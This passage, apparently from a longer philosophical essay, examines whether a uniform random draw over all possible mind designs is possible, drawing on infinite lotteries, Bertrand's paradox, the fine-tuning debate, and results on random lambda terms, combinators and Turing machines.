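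Egan's procedure is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a lottery would work, but it shows how much one would have to know to run it safely. The conceptory relies on centuries of maps of which fields are safe to change. It runs the lottery to extend those maps and keep the society from stagnating, not to be fair to possible citizens. This raises a moral question about the orphan, who bears the risk of a thousand untested changes so that later children can benefit from the results. The founders translated the first seeds from human DNA, so every orphan is a variation on a human mind. The maps and the human starting point make the lottery relatively safe, but they also restrict it to minds like those of its designers.

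## Does a uniform distribution over all possible minds exist?

The seeds in Egan's story all have the same length, so there are finitely many of them, and each could have an equal chance of being chosen. A lottery over every possible mind would have no limit on the length of a design. If minds are programs, there are infinitely many of them, and under the ordinary rules of probability they cannot all have the same chance.

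### Why the chances cannot all be equal

If minds that differ only in their favourite number count as different, as Yampolskiy holds, then there are infinitely many minds, because one can keep copying a mind and raising its favourite number by one. Each mind corresponds to a whole number, so all minds can be listed in the order of those whole numbers. The set of minds is therefore countable, meaning that every mind has a definite position in such a list.

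The argument must allow designs of any length, because a mind with a trillion-digit favourite number has to store the digits. It must also require each design to be finite. If a design could include a quantity with infinitely many decimal places, no list could contain all the designs.

In 1933, Andrei Kolmogorov published what became the standard axioms of probability. One is that the chances of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. Another, called countable additivity, is that if no two events on a list can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their separate chances, even if the list is infinite. Now suppose that every design has the same chance *p*.

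- If *p* is greater than zero, then *p* + *p* + *p* + … grows beyond every limit.
- If *p* is zero, then 0 + 0 + 0 + … is still zero.
- The sum has to be 1, so no value of *p* works.

This problem arises when infinitely many separate items can be put in a list. Other infinite sets can have a uniform distribution, as the points on a dartboard do. Any ordinary distribution over an infinite list is very unequal. However the creator spreads the probability, some finite part of the list will have at least 99% of it, and the infinitely many remaining designs will share the rest.

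Legg and Hutter (2006) met the same obstacle in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wanted to combine an agent's results over every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so "we cannot simply take a uniform distribution over them". Instead, they gave more weight to environments with short programs. They had an independent reason to do this, because they thought an intelligent agent should expect simple explanations to be true. A creator who wants to treat all designs alike has no such reason to favour simple minds.

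### Which assumption to give up

In *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, Wenmackers and Horsten (2010) list four things people expect of a fair lottery: every ticket has the same chance of winning, every combination of tickets has some chance of including the winner, that chance is the sum of the chances of the tickets in the combination, and the way the tickets are numbered makes no difference. A lottery with infinitely many tickets can't meet all four expectations, although one with ninety tickets does.

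They first give up the assumption that numbering makes no difference. The even numbers can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers (2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3 and so on), and so can the odd numbers. If numbering made no difference, an even winner and an odd winner would each be as likely as any winner at all. Some number is certain to win, so each would have a probability of 1, and the probability of an even or an odd winner would be 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible.

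Wenmackers and Horsten admit that this loss is uncomfortable. It is easier to accept for whole numbers, which have a natural order, than for minds. A mind gets a number only through the language used to write down its design, so a lottery that depends on the numbering depends on something unrelated to the minds.

The probabilist Bruno de Finetti proposed keeping equal chances and giving up countable additivity. In his theory, chances must add up only for finite collections of designs. Each design can then have a chance of zero, while the whole set has a chance of 1 and the even-numbered designs have a chance of one half. He thought it arbitrary to require additivity for countable collections but not larger ones. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, argues similarly from cases like the dartboard, where the dart is certain to land on some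 point although each point has a chance of zero. If the zeros don't have to add up to zero there, it is unclear why they must for a countable set.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes complained that de Finetti was claiming, in disguise, that infinitely many zeros can add up to one (Wenmackers 2023, *Uniform probability in cosmology*). Jaynes held that an infinite set makes sense in probability only as the limit of a definite sequence of finite sets. But de Finetti's theory contains no contradiction, and it has serious defenders. Wenmackers notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defended finite additivity in statistics partly because of Joseph Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan's 1995 analysis of what it could mean to draw a random whole number. So a uniform distribution over all minds does exist, if we accept a weaker meaning of "distribution" that requires only finite additivity.

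This weaker notion discards a lot of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a lottery in which God draws one of all the positive whole numbers, and participants may choose between tickets 1 to 100 and tickets 101 to 1,000,000. Almost anyone would take the larger bundle. On de Finetti's theory, each bundle has exactly zero chance of winning, so the chances provide no reason to prefer either.

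Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, avoid this result by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. They use an infinite number, α, for the number of tickets and give each ticket a chance of 1/α. The bundles now have chances of 100/α and 999,900/α, so the larger one is better.

Pruss credits the philosopher Timothy McGrew with the objection that infinitesimals lead to a contradiction. Let each ticket have the infinitesimal chance *i*. The total is *i* + *i* + *i* + …, but if we group the tickets in pairs, it is 2*i* + 2*i* + 2*i* + …, which looks twice as large. This rules out combining infinitesimals with countable additivity. Benci and colleagues replace countable additivity with a rule under which a sum depends on how many terms it has. There are α tickets but only α/2 pairs, so both sums equal 1.

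Their theory leaves some chances undetermined. The chance of drawing an even number is either 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α), depending on a technical choice that amounts to deciding whether α is even or odd. That difference is negligible, but Wenmackers notes that the choice makes a finite difference for some other sets. De Finetti himself dismissed infinitesimals as "a useless complication of language", and Pruss (2014) argues in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries* that they are much too small to represent the chance that a single ticket wins.

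John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, insists that how the tickets are numbered must make no difference, and he gives up numerical probabilities to keep that principle. In his system, as Wenmackers describes it, any finite set of tickets is "unlikely" to include the winner, though a larger finite set is less unlikely than a smaller one. Any infinite set that leaves out infinitely many tickets is "as likely as not" to include it. This suits minds, which have no natural numbering, but the creator learns very little from it. If infinitely many designs would be happy and infinitely many would be miserable, happy and miserable draws are each as likely as not, even if she has a list with a million miserable designs for every happy one.

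| Approach | Chance of one given design | Chance of an even-numbered design | What one gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | cannot be the same for all | depends on the distribution | equal chances |
| Finite additivity | 0 | 1/2 | adding up infinitely many chances |
| Infinitesimals | 1/α | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) | chances that are ordinary numbers |
| Norton's system | "unlikely" | "as likely as not" | numerical chances |

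### How the order of the list changes the answer

The figure of one half for even numbers comes from a limiting frequency. Half of the first ten whole numbers are even, and so are half of the first thousand, and the share gets ever closer to one half as the list gets longer. But the same numbers can be listed in a different order:

1, 3, **2**, 5, 7, **4**, 9, 11, **6**, 13, 15, **8**, …

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the list now has two odd numbers for each even one, so the limiting frequency of even numbers is one third. With ninety-nine odd numbers before each even one, it would be one hundredth. Jaynes remarked that the chance of a random whole number being even can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on how one approaches the limit. Wenmackers agrees that the usual order is simple and natural but points out that it is still a choice.

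Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, reason that human minds can perform only a limited number of cognitive algorithms, and conclude that "the majority of possible minds is more intelligent than human minds". This would hold if only finitely many minds were no more intelligent than humans, because their share of an infinite list of minds would tend to zero in any order. But Yampolskiy's own examples show that there are infinitely many such minds, since a dim mind can have any number as its favourite. With both groups infinite, "majority" has no definite meaning until someone chooses an order for the list. The more intelligent minds could have a limiting frequency of 99% in one order and 1% in another.

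Some questions have no answer even after the order is fixed. The *God's Lottery* article gives the example of whole numbers with an odd number of digits, which make up about 10% of the numbers up to a million and about 90% of the numbers up to ten million. The share keeps swinging forever. Mind designs have the same problem. Suppose we list all strings of bits from shortest to longest and ask what share have an even length. The share is about two thirds each time we finish an even length and about one third each time we finish an odd length, so it never settles.

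De Finetti's theory allows such sets to have a chance, but it doesn't determine what it is. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) reviews three standards of uniformity that Oliver Schirokauer and Kadane studied. The first requires a set's chance to match its limiting frequency wherever it has one. The second requires a set's chance to stay the same when every number in it increases by the same amount. The third requires only that all possible remainders after division by a given whole number be equally likely, so remainders of 0, 1 and 2 after division by three each have a chance of one third. Many different distributions meet even the strictest standard, matching limiting frequencies, so a creator who wanted to sample minds uniformly would still have to choose a distribution.

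### Carrying out the draw

Even if a uniform distribution over an infinite list of designs can be defined, nobody knows a practical way to draw from it. Suppose the creator tosses coins and feeds the results to a computer until it outputs a design. If this process is certain to finish, each design has an ordinary probability of being chosen, and these probabilities add up to 1. By the three-line proof, they can't all be equal, so no program of this kind can choose uniformly.

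Pruss (2017) describes a machine that avoids the proof by relying on extraordinary luck. It tosses infinitely many coins, arranged in infinitely many rows, without anyone looking. Each row could contain exactly one tails, though the probability of this is zero. A robot completes infinitely many inspections to check whether this has happened. If it has, each row supplies one fair draw, because the position of its only tails could be any whole number. Norton and Pruss (2017), in *Correction to John D. Norton “How to build an infinite lottery machine”*, observe that successful designs seem to need exotic processes of this sort. Norton (2019), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, argues that any machine made from ordinary randomisers either has zero probability of producing a result that someone can read or produces a result that nobody can read. His most hopeful case, in *How to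 Build An Infinite Lottery Machine*, is a highly idealised mechanism based on quantum theory.

Even a working machine would be of no use to the creator. Only finitely many designs fit in any given amount of storage, however large, and a fair infinite lottery gives any finite set of designs a zero or infinitesimal chance of containing the winner. She could therefore be practically certain that the winning design would be too long to store, let alone run.

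Repeated draws would be strange too. Suppose she draws two designs and looks at the length of one. Only finitely many designs are no longer than that, so she should be practically certain that the other is longer. But she would have concluded the opposite if she had looked at the other one first.

### Designs with continuous parameters

Some designs are easier to describe by quantities that vary smoothly, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons. If a design has a thousand parameters, each between −1 and 1, the possible designs fill a bounded region of a thousand-dimensional space. This region has a volume, so a uniform distribution over it exists, just as one exists over a dartboard. (The volume depends on which parameters one uses, as the dartboard's inner disc showed.)

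No uniform distribution exists for a parameter that can take any real value. The line of possible values can be divided into pieces of length one, such as 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. A uniform distribution would give every piece the same chance, and the pieces form an infinite list, so the three-line proof applies to them.

Spaces with infinitely many dimensions are worse, because even a bounded region in them may have no usable volume. A design might need such a space if it included a complete rule for responding to every possible shade of light, since it would have a separate value to set for each shade. In a space like this, a ball of radius 1 can hold infinitely many balls of radius 1/4, each centred halfway to the edge along a different one of infinitely many perpendicular directions. The centres of the small balls are about 0.71 apart, so the balls do not touch. If they all have the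 same positive volume, the large ball has infinite volume, and if they have zero volume, it is hard to see what "volume" is measuring.

One exception is the set of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, which does have a uniform distribution, just as infinite sequences of coin tosses do. But a single draw from it would be an infinitely long design, which nobody could finish writing down.

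### The same problem in arguments about fine-tuning

Philosophers of religion have argued at length about how to assign probabilities when a range of possibilities has no limit. According to the fine-tuning argument, life could not exist if certain physical constants were much different from what they are. Proponents argue that the constants are unlikely to have values that allow life by chance, since such values are a very small part of the possible range, and they take this as evidence for a designer.

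Pruss's 2003 paper illustrates the fine-tuning argument with a constant K, which equals 12.4 and allows life only between 8.0 and 20.2. If K had to be a positive number less than a million, a uniform distribution would give the life-permitting range a probability of about 0.0000122. But suppose K could be any positive number. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, object that no uniform distribution then exists, so there is no basis for calling the range improbable. This is often called the normalisability objection, because "normalising" a distribution means making its total equal 1. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2014), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, also argue that even if the universe is fine-tuned, it does not follow that it is improbable.

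One could reply by calculating the chance that K allows life when K is limited to a finite range, then letting that range grow. The chance shrinks towards zero, as the argument requires. But McGrew and colleagues point out that the same happens however wide the finite range of life-permitting values is. If life were possible for any K between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000, nobody would be amazed to find K there, yet the chance would also shrink to zero, so this "coarse-tuning" argument would be exactly as good as the original.

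Pruss accepts this consequence and defends the coarse-tuning argument. He imagines learning that a large bomb will explode tomorrow somewhere in an infinite universe, with no bias towards any place. People on Earth would have nothing to fear, although no ordinary probability distribution describes their situation. To support this, he describes a bet in which you lose a hundred dollars if the bomb explodes within a thousand miles of Earth and win a dollar otherwise. Suppose you will be told before you bet whether the explosion will be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles. If it will, the odds are still hugely in your favour, and if it won't, you are sure to win. You should bet in either case, so you might as well bet without being told. Pruss concludes that we can reason sensibly about such cases with finite additivity. He also concedes that rewriting a physical law with a different constant can make the same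 life-permitting range look large or small, and that he can't solve this problem.

His defence of finite additivity does not show how to run the mind lottery. People only need reasonable expectations about the bomb's location, and nobody on Earth has to select it. The creator has to select a design, and finite additivity gives her no method for doing so. She can, however, limit the length of designs, since that is only a decision about which lottery to run. The fine-tuning argument lacks this option, because assuming that K must be less than a million is a claim about physics that may be false.

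### What a cut-off does to the lottery

Physics offers some support for a cut-off, which is a limit on the size of designs that makes the space finite. Yampolskiy observes that although there is no largest mind in the abstract, the largest mind that anyone could embody may be at the physical limits of computation. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a bound on how much information a region can contain, given its size and energy. By his formula, a kilogram of matter within ten centimetres of a central point can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Excluding designs too large for any physical object to contain seems to lose nothing, because they could never be instantiated.

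A uniform draw is easy if designs are limited to *n* bits. The creator tosses a coin *n* + 1 times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She crosses out everything up to and including the first 1, and what remains is the design. If there is no 1, she starts again. Every string of at most *n* bits is equally likely, and if she wants only minds, she can discard the strings that fail her test for being a mind.

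This method also shows how strongly the cut-off affects the result. Half the time the first toss is heads, and the design has the maximum length of *n* bits. A quarter of the time the first heads comes on the second toss, and the design is one bit shorter. The chance of no heads in the first ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, so about 99.9% of draws are less than 10 bits below the limit. With a limit of a trillion bits, drawing a design at least a million bits shorter would require the creator to toss a million tails in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^301,030.

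Most minds, like most strings, are close to the length limit if minds count as different whenever their files differ and the language lets one add an ignored bit to the end of any file. Each mind of a given length then yields two that are one bit longer, so the number of minds at least doubles with every extra bit, and at least 99.9% of them are within 10 bits of the limit.

Fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* bits can be compressed by more than 10 bits. The cut-off therefore determines both the length and the complexity of a typical randomly drawn string. A mind could be much simpler than the file that encodes it, however, because much of the file's complexity could be in bits that the mind never uses.

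If the cut-off is very generous, its exact value stops mattering for some questions but not for others. Almost exactly half the strings begin with a 1 under any large limit. But the share of even-length strings switches between about one third and two thirds each time the limit rises by one bit, and the typical length keeps growing with the limit. If one creator allows designs ten bits longer than another does, about 99.9% of her draws will be longer than anything the other could have drawn. This is true even if both limits are around a trillion bits.

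Uniform sampling over continuous designs is just as sensitive to the limits chosen. Suppose one creator lets each of a thousand parameters range from −1 to 1, and another lets each range from −2 to 2. The second region has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the first, so only about one in 10³⁰¹ of the second creator's draws would fall inside the first region.

Physics doesn't determine where the limit should be, because Bekenstein's bound grows with the size and energy of the object. Two kilograms of matter could hold twice as many bits as one kilogram in the same space. The creator has to decide how large a machine to allow each mind, and nearly every mind drawn uniformly would have a design that almost fills the machine.

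## Does the result depend on how the designs are described?

Once the creator has limited the length of designs, or bounded every continuous parameter, she can sample uniformly. But there may be more than one way to do so, just as darts can be spread evenly over a board's area or over distance from its centre. If minds are like this, two creators could sample uniformly from the same set of minds and still produce very different populations because they described the designs differently.

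### The principle of indifference

Pierre-Simon Laplace and other early writers on probability thought it obvious that if we have no reason to expect one case more than another, the cases are equally probable. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticised this rule, named it the principle of indifference in 1921. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, notes that people have used it successfully on problems ranging from coin flips to statistical mechanics.

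The principle gives each face of a die a chance of one sixth when we count the faces as the cases. We could also divide the outcomes into "six" and "not six", but those two cases shouldn't get equal chances, because "not six" covers five faces. The faces are obviously the right cases to count for a die, but the principle provides no method for finding the right cases when they are less obvious.

Although the principle is about belief rather than action, a creator who has no reason to prefer any design might use it to justify a lottery that gives every design an equal chance. If the principle supports several incompatible sets of chances, it doesn't determine which lottery to hold.

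### Chords, wine and water

In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem about chords, which are straight lines that join two points on a circle. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle.

If the circle has a radius of 1, a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within a distance of 1/2 from the centre. Bertrand gave three ways to calculate the chance:

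- **Endpoints.** Pick two points on the circle, with all positions equally likely, and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is long only if the second point is on the arc opposite the first. The chance is 1/3.
- **Distance.** Pick a direction from the centre and a distance between 0 and 1, with all directions and all distances equally likely. Draw the chord that crosses that direction at right angles at that distance. It is long if the distance is less than 1/2, so the chance is 1/2.
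- **Midpoint.** Pick a point inside the circle, uniformly by area, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. It is long if the point is in the inner disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

All three methods treat every direction alike. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), that is all the principle of indifference requires here, and a theorem in the same work shows that any probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with this requirement. For example, drawing chords in random directions, always at a distance of 0.9 from the centre, never produces a long one, while using a distance of 0.1 always does. Mixing these two methods in different proportions gives every probability in between.

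The wine and water paradox is harder to blame on a vague question than the chord problem, where "draw a chord" seems to leave out an instruction. A glass contains between a third as much and three times as much wine as water. What is the chance that it contains at most twice as much wine as water?

The ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. If all values are equally likely, the chance that it is at most 2 is (2 − 1/3) ÷ (3 − 1/3), or 5/8. The ratio of water to wine is also between 1/3 and 3, and it is at least 1/2 whenever the ratio of wine to water is at most 2. If all values of this second ratio are equally likely, the chance is (3 − 1/2) ÷ (3 − 1/3), or 15/16. The share of wine in the glass is between 1/4 and 3/4, and if all values of the share are equally likely, the chance is 5/6. Each of these three quantities describes the mixture completely and can be calculated from either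 of the others.

Some parameters of a mind design can be described in more than one way. Suppose the creator lets the time a mind takes for one step of thought vary between 1 and 10 milliseconds, so that its speed varies between 100 and 1,000 steps per second. The chance of getting a mind that takes more than 500 steps per second is 1/9 (about 11%) if she draws the time uniformly, but 5/9 (about 56%) if she draws the speed uniformly. Neither method seems to treat minds more equally than the other.

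### An agent with ten situations

The same problem can arise with finite sets, not only with infinite ones like the chords and the mixtures. Suppose an agent can face only ten situations, and either acts or refrains in each. A table with ten entries describes everything it would do, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such tables. If every table is equally likely, the chance that the agent always does the same thing is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%, because only two tables have the same entry throughout.

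Another creator describes agents by how active they are, that is, by the number of situations (from 0 to 10) in which they act. She draws this number uniformly, then picks at random which situations they are. Two of the eleven possible numbers, 0 and 10, give an agent that always does the same thing, so the chance of getting such an agent is 2/11, or about 18%. That is 93 times as high as before, although both creators are choosing from the same 1,024 agents.

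The lotteries also differ in how predictable their agents are. Agents drawn by activity level have something like a character, which most agents drawn as tables lack. Suppose an agent has acted in nine situations and is about to face the tenth. If the creator drew tables, the chance that it will act again is one half, because its earlier choices are no guide to its next one. If she drew activity levels, the agent that acts in all ten situations had a 1/11 chance of being drawn. Ten different agents act in exactly nine situations and share a 1/11 chance, so the one that refrains only in the tenth had a 1/110 chance. The odds are therefore ten to one that the agent will act again.

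If minds with the same behaviour count as the same mind, there is a convincing case that tables are the neutral description, because each table is one agent, while an activity level groups many agents together. For example, 252 agents act in exactly five situations, and the second creator gives all of them together the same chance as the single agent that always acts. But a table also groups many different programs that produce it. If programs are the points of the space, a uniform draw will favour any table that more programs produce. Anyone who prefers tables has to explain why we should ignore differences between programs but not differences between agents with the same activity level.

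Tables also depend on how we divide up the situations. Suppose one of the ten is "someone asks for help", and the creator splits it into four situations, for requests from friends, strangers, children and rivals. There are now thirteen situations and 8,192 tables, and the chance of an agent that always does the same thing falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, even though the agent's world hasn't changed.

Activity levels have a different weakness because they depend on what we call "acting". Suppose that in every situation the agent can either speak or stay silent, and that speaking counts as acting. The agent that always speaks has a chance of 1/11. Now suppose the creator decides that in five of the situations, where someone is trying to provoke the agent, staying silent counts as acting instead. The agent that always speaks now acts in only five situations, so it shares its 1/11 with 251 others and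 its chance drops to 1/2,772. Changing the labels wouldn't affect a table lottery. So each description has a dependence that the other lacks or has to a lesser degree, and a creator can't avoid both dependences.

### Random programs in two languages

If designs are programs, describing them differently can mean using a different programming language. Computer scientists have studied how much the choice of language matters by comparing two very simple languages that can compute the same functions.

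Alonzo Church devised the lambda calculus in the 1930s. Its programs consist of variables, lambdas and applications. A lambda creates a function and names its input, so λx.x is the function that returns its input x unchanged. An application gives an input to a function. To run a program, we repeatedly replace variables with the inputs they stand for. Some programs never finish. For example, λx.(x x) applies its input to itself, so giving it a copy of itself produces the same program again.

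Combinatory logic, which Moses Schönfinkel introduced and Haskell Curry later developed, has no variables. Its programs, called combinators, apply three basic operations to one another:

- I returns its input.
- K takes two inputs and returns the first.
- S takes three inputs, gives the third to each of the other two, and applies the first result to the second.

The combinator S I I (S I I) turns back into itself after a few steps, so it can also run forever.

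In *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) studied what share of all programs of a given size are strongly normalizing, meaning that they stop no matter what order their steps are carried out in. Each program counted equally. As the size grows, the share approaches 100% in the lambda calculus but zero in combinatory logic.

Almost every large combinator contains S I I (S I I), a part that can be run forever without finishing. This is because a long random combinator is like a long random text, which will almost certainly contain any given short word.

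In the lambda calculus, a variable can refer to any lambda that encloses it. David and colleagues counted lambdas and applications towards a program's size but not variables, so the variables in a program with many nested lambdas can be connected in a huge number of ways without making the program larger. Nearly all large programs therefore have many nested lambdas, and a typical variable in them refers to a lambda far away. A self-contained piece of a program, such as a loop, needs all its variables to refer to lambdas inside it. This becomes less likely as programs grow, so almost no large program contains any particular self-contained piece.

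The answers differ, even though any program in one language can be translated into the other, because translation changes the size of programs. The usual translation from lambda calculus to combinatory logic replaces variables with large numbers of combinators, and David and colleagues estimate the size of the result at around 3 to the power of the original size. A lambda program of size 20 could become a combinator of size 3.5 billion. The well-behaved programs still exist in combinatory logic, but they are so long that other programs of the same length vastly outnumber them.

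However, a combinator can fail to be strongly normalizing and still stop, if its loop is in a part that K discards before that part is run. In *On the likelihood of normalisation in combinatory logic*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc (2016) studied combinators run with the leftmost, outermost step always first, an order that reaches a final result whenever there is one. They proved that at least 34% of large combinators built only from S and K stop. They also ran 1,200 random combinators, each with 50 million applications, for up to 1,000 steps. All but 176 stopped, which suggests that the true figure is about 85%. Some share of large combinators still never stops in any order, whereas in David and colleagues' version of the lambda calculus that share shrinks to zero as terms get larger.

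The answer can change even without a change of language. Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorics of λ-terms*, kept the lambda calculus but made a variable cost more the further it is from its lambda. For example, λx.λy.x has a size of 2 by the earlier count and 4 by theirs. Because distant references are now expensive, most variables refer to nearby lambdas, and self-contained pieces become common. Almost every large program then contains a loop, so the share of strongly normalizing programs approaches zero. (They included programs in which some variables have no lambda, which David and colleagues left out. But about 13% of large programs in their count have no such variables, so the result holds for those programs too.)

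| Language | What counts towards size | Share of large programs that stop in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda calculus, as David and colleagues measure it | lambdas and applications | approaches 100% |
| Lambda calculus, with a cost for distant variables | lambdas, applications, and variables according to distance | approaches 0% |
| Combinatory logic | applications | approaches 0%, though about 85% seem to stop in the best order |

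Most random programs would presumably fail any reasonable test for being a mind, so these results don't show what share of randomly drawn minds would get stuck in a loop. But they undermine the hope that differences between descriptions will fade once designs are large enough, because here raising the size limit moves the answers further apart.

### What the creator can do about it

Bertrand seems to have thought his problem was badly posed, and many people agree that it has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, suggest asking what one physically throws. A stick that lands across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles that land on its edge give 1/3, and one pebble that lands inside it gives 1/4.

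This helps anyone who has to perform a draw, because any actual method has definite odds. Norton makes a similar point about dice in *Problems for Probability*. Their chances are clear because we make them as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. But a creator of minds can't get all her odds from physics. Fair coins make every sequence of heads and tails equally likely, but she has to decide which design each sequence stands for. If half of all sequences stood for Omar, the lottery would be rigged even though the coins were fair. Calling the problem underspecified shows that she has to choose a description, but not which one to choose.

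Nicholas Shackel thinks this response concedes too much to save the principle of indifference. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* (2007), he considers two strategies. One splits Bertrand's question into several questions, each with its own answer, and the other tries to show that the original question has a single answer. He rejects the first and sees no reason to expect the second to succeed, so he concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. His 2024 book of almost the same title proposes a more general principle about evidence that limits when indifference applies. Equal probabilities suit a shuffled pack of cards because, as Shackel says, we have equal reason to expect any card. A creator with no such evidence about minds could still hold a uniform lottery, but she couldn't claim that the principle of indifference required it.

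Norton goes further and denies that probabilities can represent complete ignorance. On his view, someone who knows nothing relevant should take the same attitude to a possibility as to each of the narrower possibilities it contains. She would be equally ignorant about whether an agent acts in exactly five of ten situations and whether it acts in the first five and no others. But there are 252 ways to act in exactly five situations, and if each were as probable as all of them together, every one of those probabilities would have to be zero.

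An observer who accepts Norton's view can refuse to give any odds. The creator can't, because her machine will produce some designs more often than others, or all equally often, whatever she believes. But she should not treat a uniform draw as an expression of her ignorance. *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) treats statisticians' starting probabilities as tools for handling data rather than as truths. Enough data can usually correct a poor starting point, but it can't correct the creator's choice, because her distribution determines which minds exist.

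Another response is that some descriptions are more natural than others. This is plausible for extreme cases, such as the code that favours Omar, and gives the creator a reason to rule them out. It helps much less in choosing between time and speed, or between tables and activity levels, because each is natural for some purpose. An engineer who programs responses one at a time will think in tables, and a psychologist who compares temperaments will think in activity levels. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret Bertrand's result as a proof that probabilities needn't stay the same when we relabel the possibilities. If so, it was a mistake to expect every natural description to give the same answer.

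Other rules for choosing probabilities have the same problem with chords. Jaynes used symmetry to try to single out one answer, but Drory argues that Jaynes's method also depends on how one selects the chord. Some statisticians recommend the distribution with maximum entropy, which is roughly the most spread-out one that fits what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that this rule does no better than the principle of indifference.

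A creator who can't choose between descriptions could average over them. If she tossed a coin to decide between tables and activity levels, the chance of an agent that always does the same thing would be about 9%. But this figure depends on the two descriptions she happened to consider, and adding a third would change it. Shackel gives a similar example, in which the answers from Bertrand's methods average to 13/36.

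She could instead average over every possible distribution. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi proposed this for chords, once someone has specified what to throw. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) proves in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, a reply to Shackel, that the average is always the uniform distribution if the averaging treats stretches of equal length alike. By the same reasoning, the agent's result is uniform over tables if the averaging treats all tables alike, but uniform over activity levels if it treats those alike instead.

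Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that averaging can't provide the notion of length. If a parameter ranges from 0 to 2, a distribution that treats equal lengths alike gives the range from 0 to 1 a probability of one half. A change of scale can shrink that range to run from 0 to 1/2 and stretch the rest to fill the gap. The range from 0 to 1/2 then has a probability of one half, although it is only a quarter of the total length. So no distribution can treat equal lengths alike and also stay the same under every such change of scale. He concludes that a notion of size has to come from the physical object that one throws. The creator of minds throws no object, so she has to supply a notion of size herself when she decides how to write the designs down.

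She can at least check which features of the population depend on how she describes the designs. In both lotteries over agents, for example, the chance that the agent acts in any particular situation is one half. She could rely on that figure under either description, but not on any estimate of how many agents would behave consistently.

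## What would a uniform draw produce?

Nobody can draw from the space of possible minds, but researchers have worked out what random draws produce in simpler spaces, such as Turing machines and neural networks. Most large random Turing machines of one common type do something trivial within a few steps. Random neural networks usually behave in a much more orderly way than tables of behaviour filled in at random, but the chance of drawing one with the abilities of a particular trained network is almost zero.

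### Machines that run off the tape

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of *n* states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. An extra state, "halt", ends the run. The table has 2*n* entries with 4(*n* + 1) possibilities each, so there are about 63 trillion five-state machines. Filling in every entry at random gives a uniform draw.

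Suppose the tape has a left-hand end, where the head starts. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that the share of machines that run off that end before halting or repeating a state approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

Their proof starts from the fact that a machine with very many states rarely repeats a state early on. With a million states, the chance of a repeat in the first hundred steps is at most about 0.5%. As long as every state is new, the machine is using table entries for the first time, and each entry is as likely to send the head left as right. The head therefore moves as if by a coin toss at each step. George Pólya showed in 1921 that a random walk like this is certain to reach the end of the tape eventually. Here the head has an even chance of running off the tape on the first step, and about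 a 92% chance of doing so within a hundred steps.

A machine that runs off the tape so early has read only a few cells. If the tape held everything a mind could perceive, almost every machine would read almost none of it.

The result depends heavily on the tape having an end. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head keeps moving until the machine returns to an earlier state. After that, its moves may no longer resemble fresh coin tosses, so the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that about 13.5% of large machines have no table entry leading to the halt state and so trivially never halt. As of 2015, it was an open question whether almost all machines with a two-way tape are as easy to classify (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*).

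Small machines with two-way tapes also tend to finish early or get stuck in a loop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports a computer-checked search for the five-state machine that runs longest before halting. That machine takes 47,176,870 steps, but more than 99.99% of the halting machines on the search list stopped before 4,100 steps. A simple check for loops classified 95.48% of the machines that never halt. One entry on the list can stand for many machines that differ only in instructions they never use, so the percentages for a uniform draw would be somewhat different.

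In everyday programming languages, a randomly drawn file can also fail because it has syntax errors. Hamkins and Miasnikov remark that if such files count as C++ programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program does nothing.

### Programs that stop late

Calude and Stay argue in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that a random program that has run for long enough will probably never stop. They reason that any program that stops can be used to describe how many steps it takes, because we can specify that number by saying "run this program and count". For a 100-bit program, this description needs only about 102 bits. Most large numbers have no description that short, so a program that is still running after a very long time can stop only at one of the few step counts that do.

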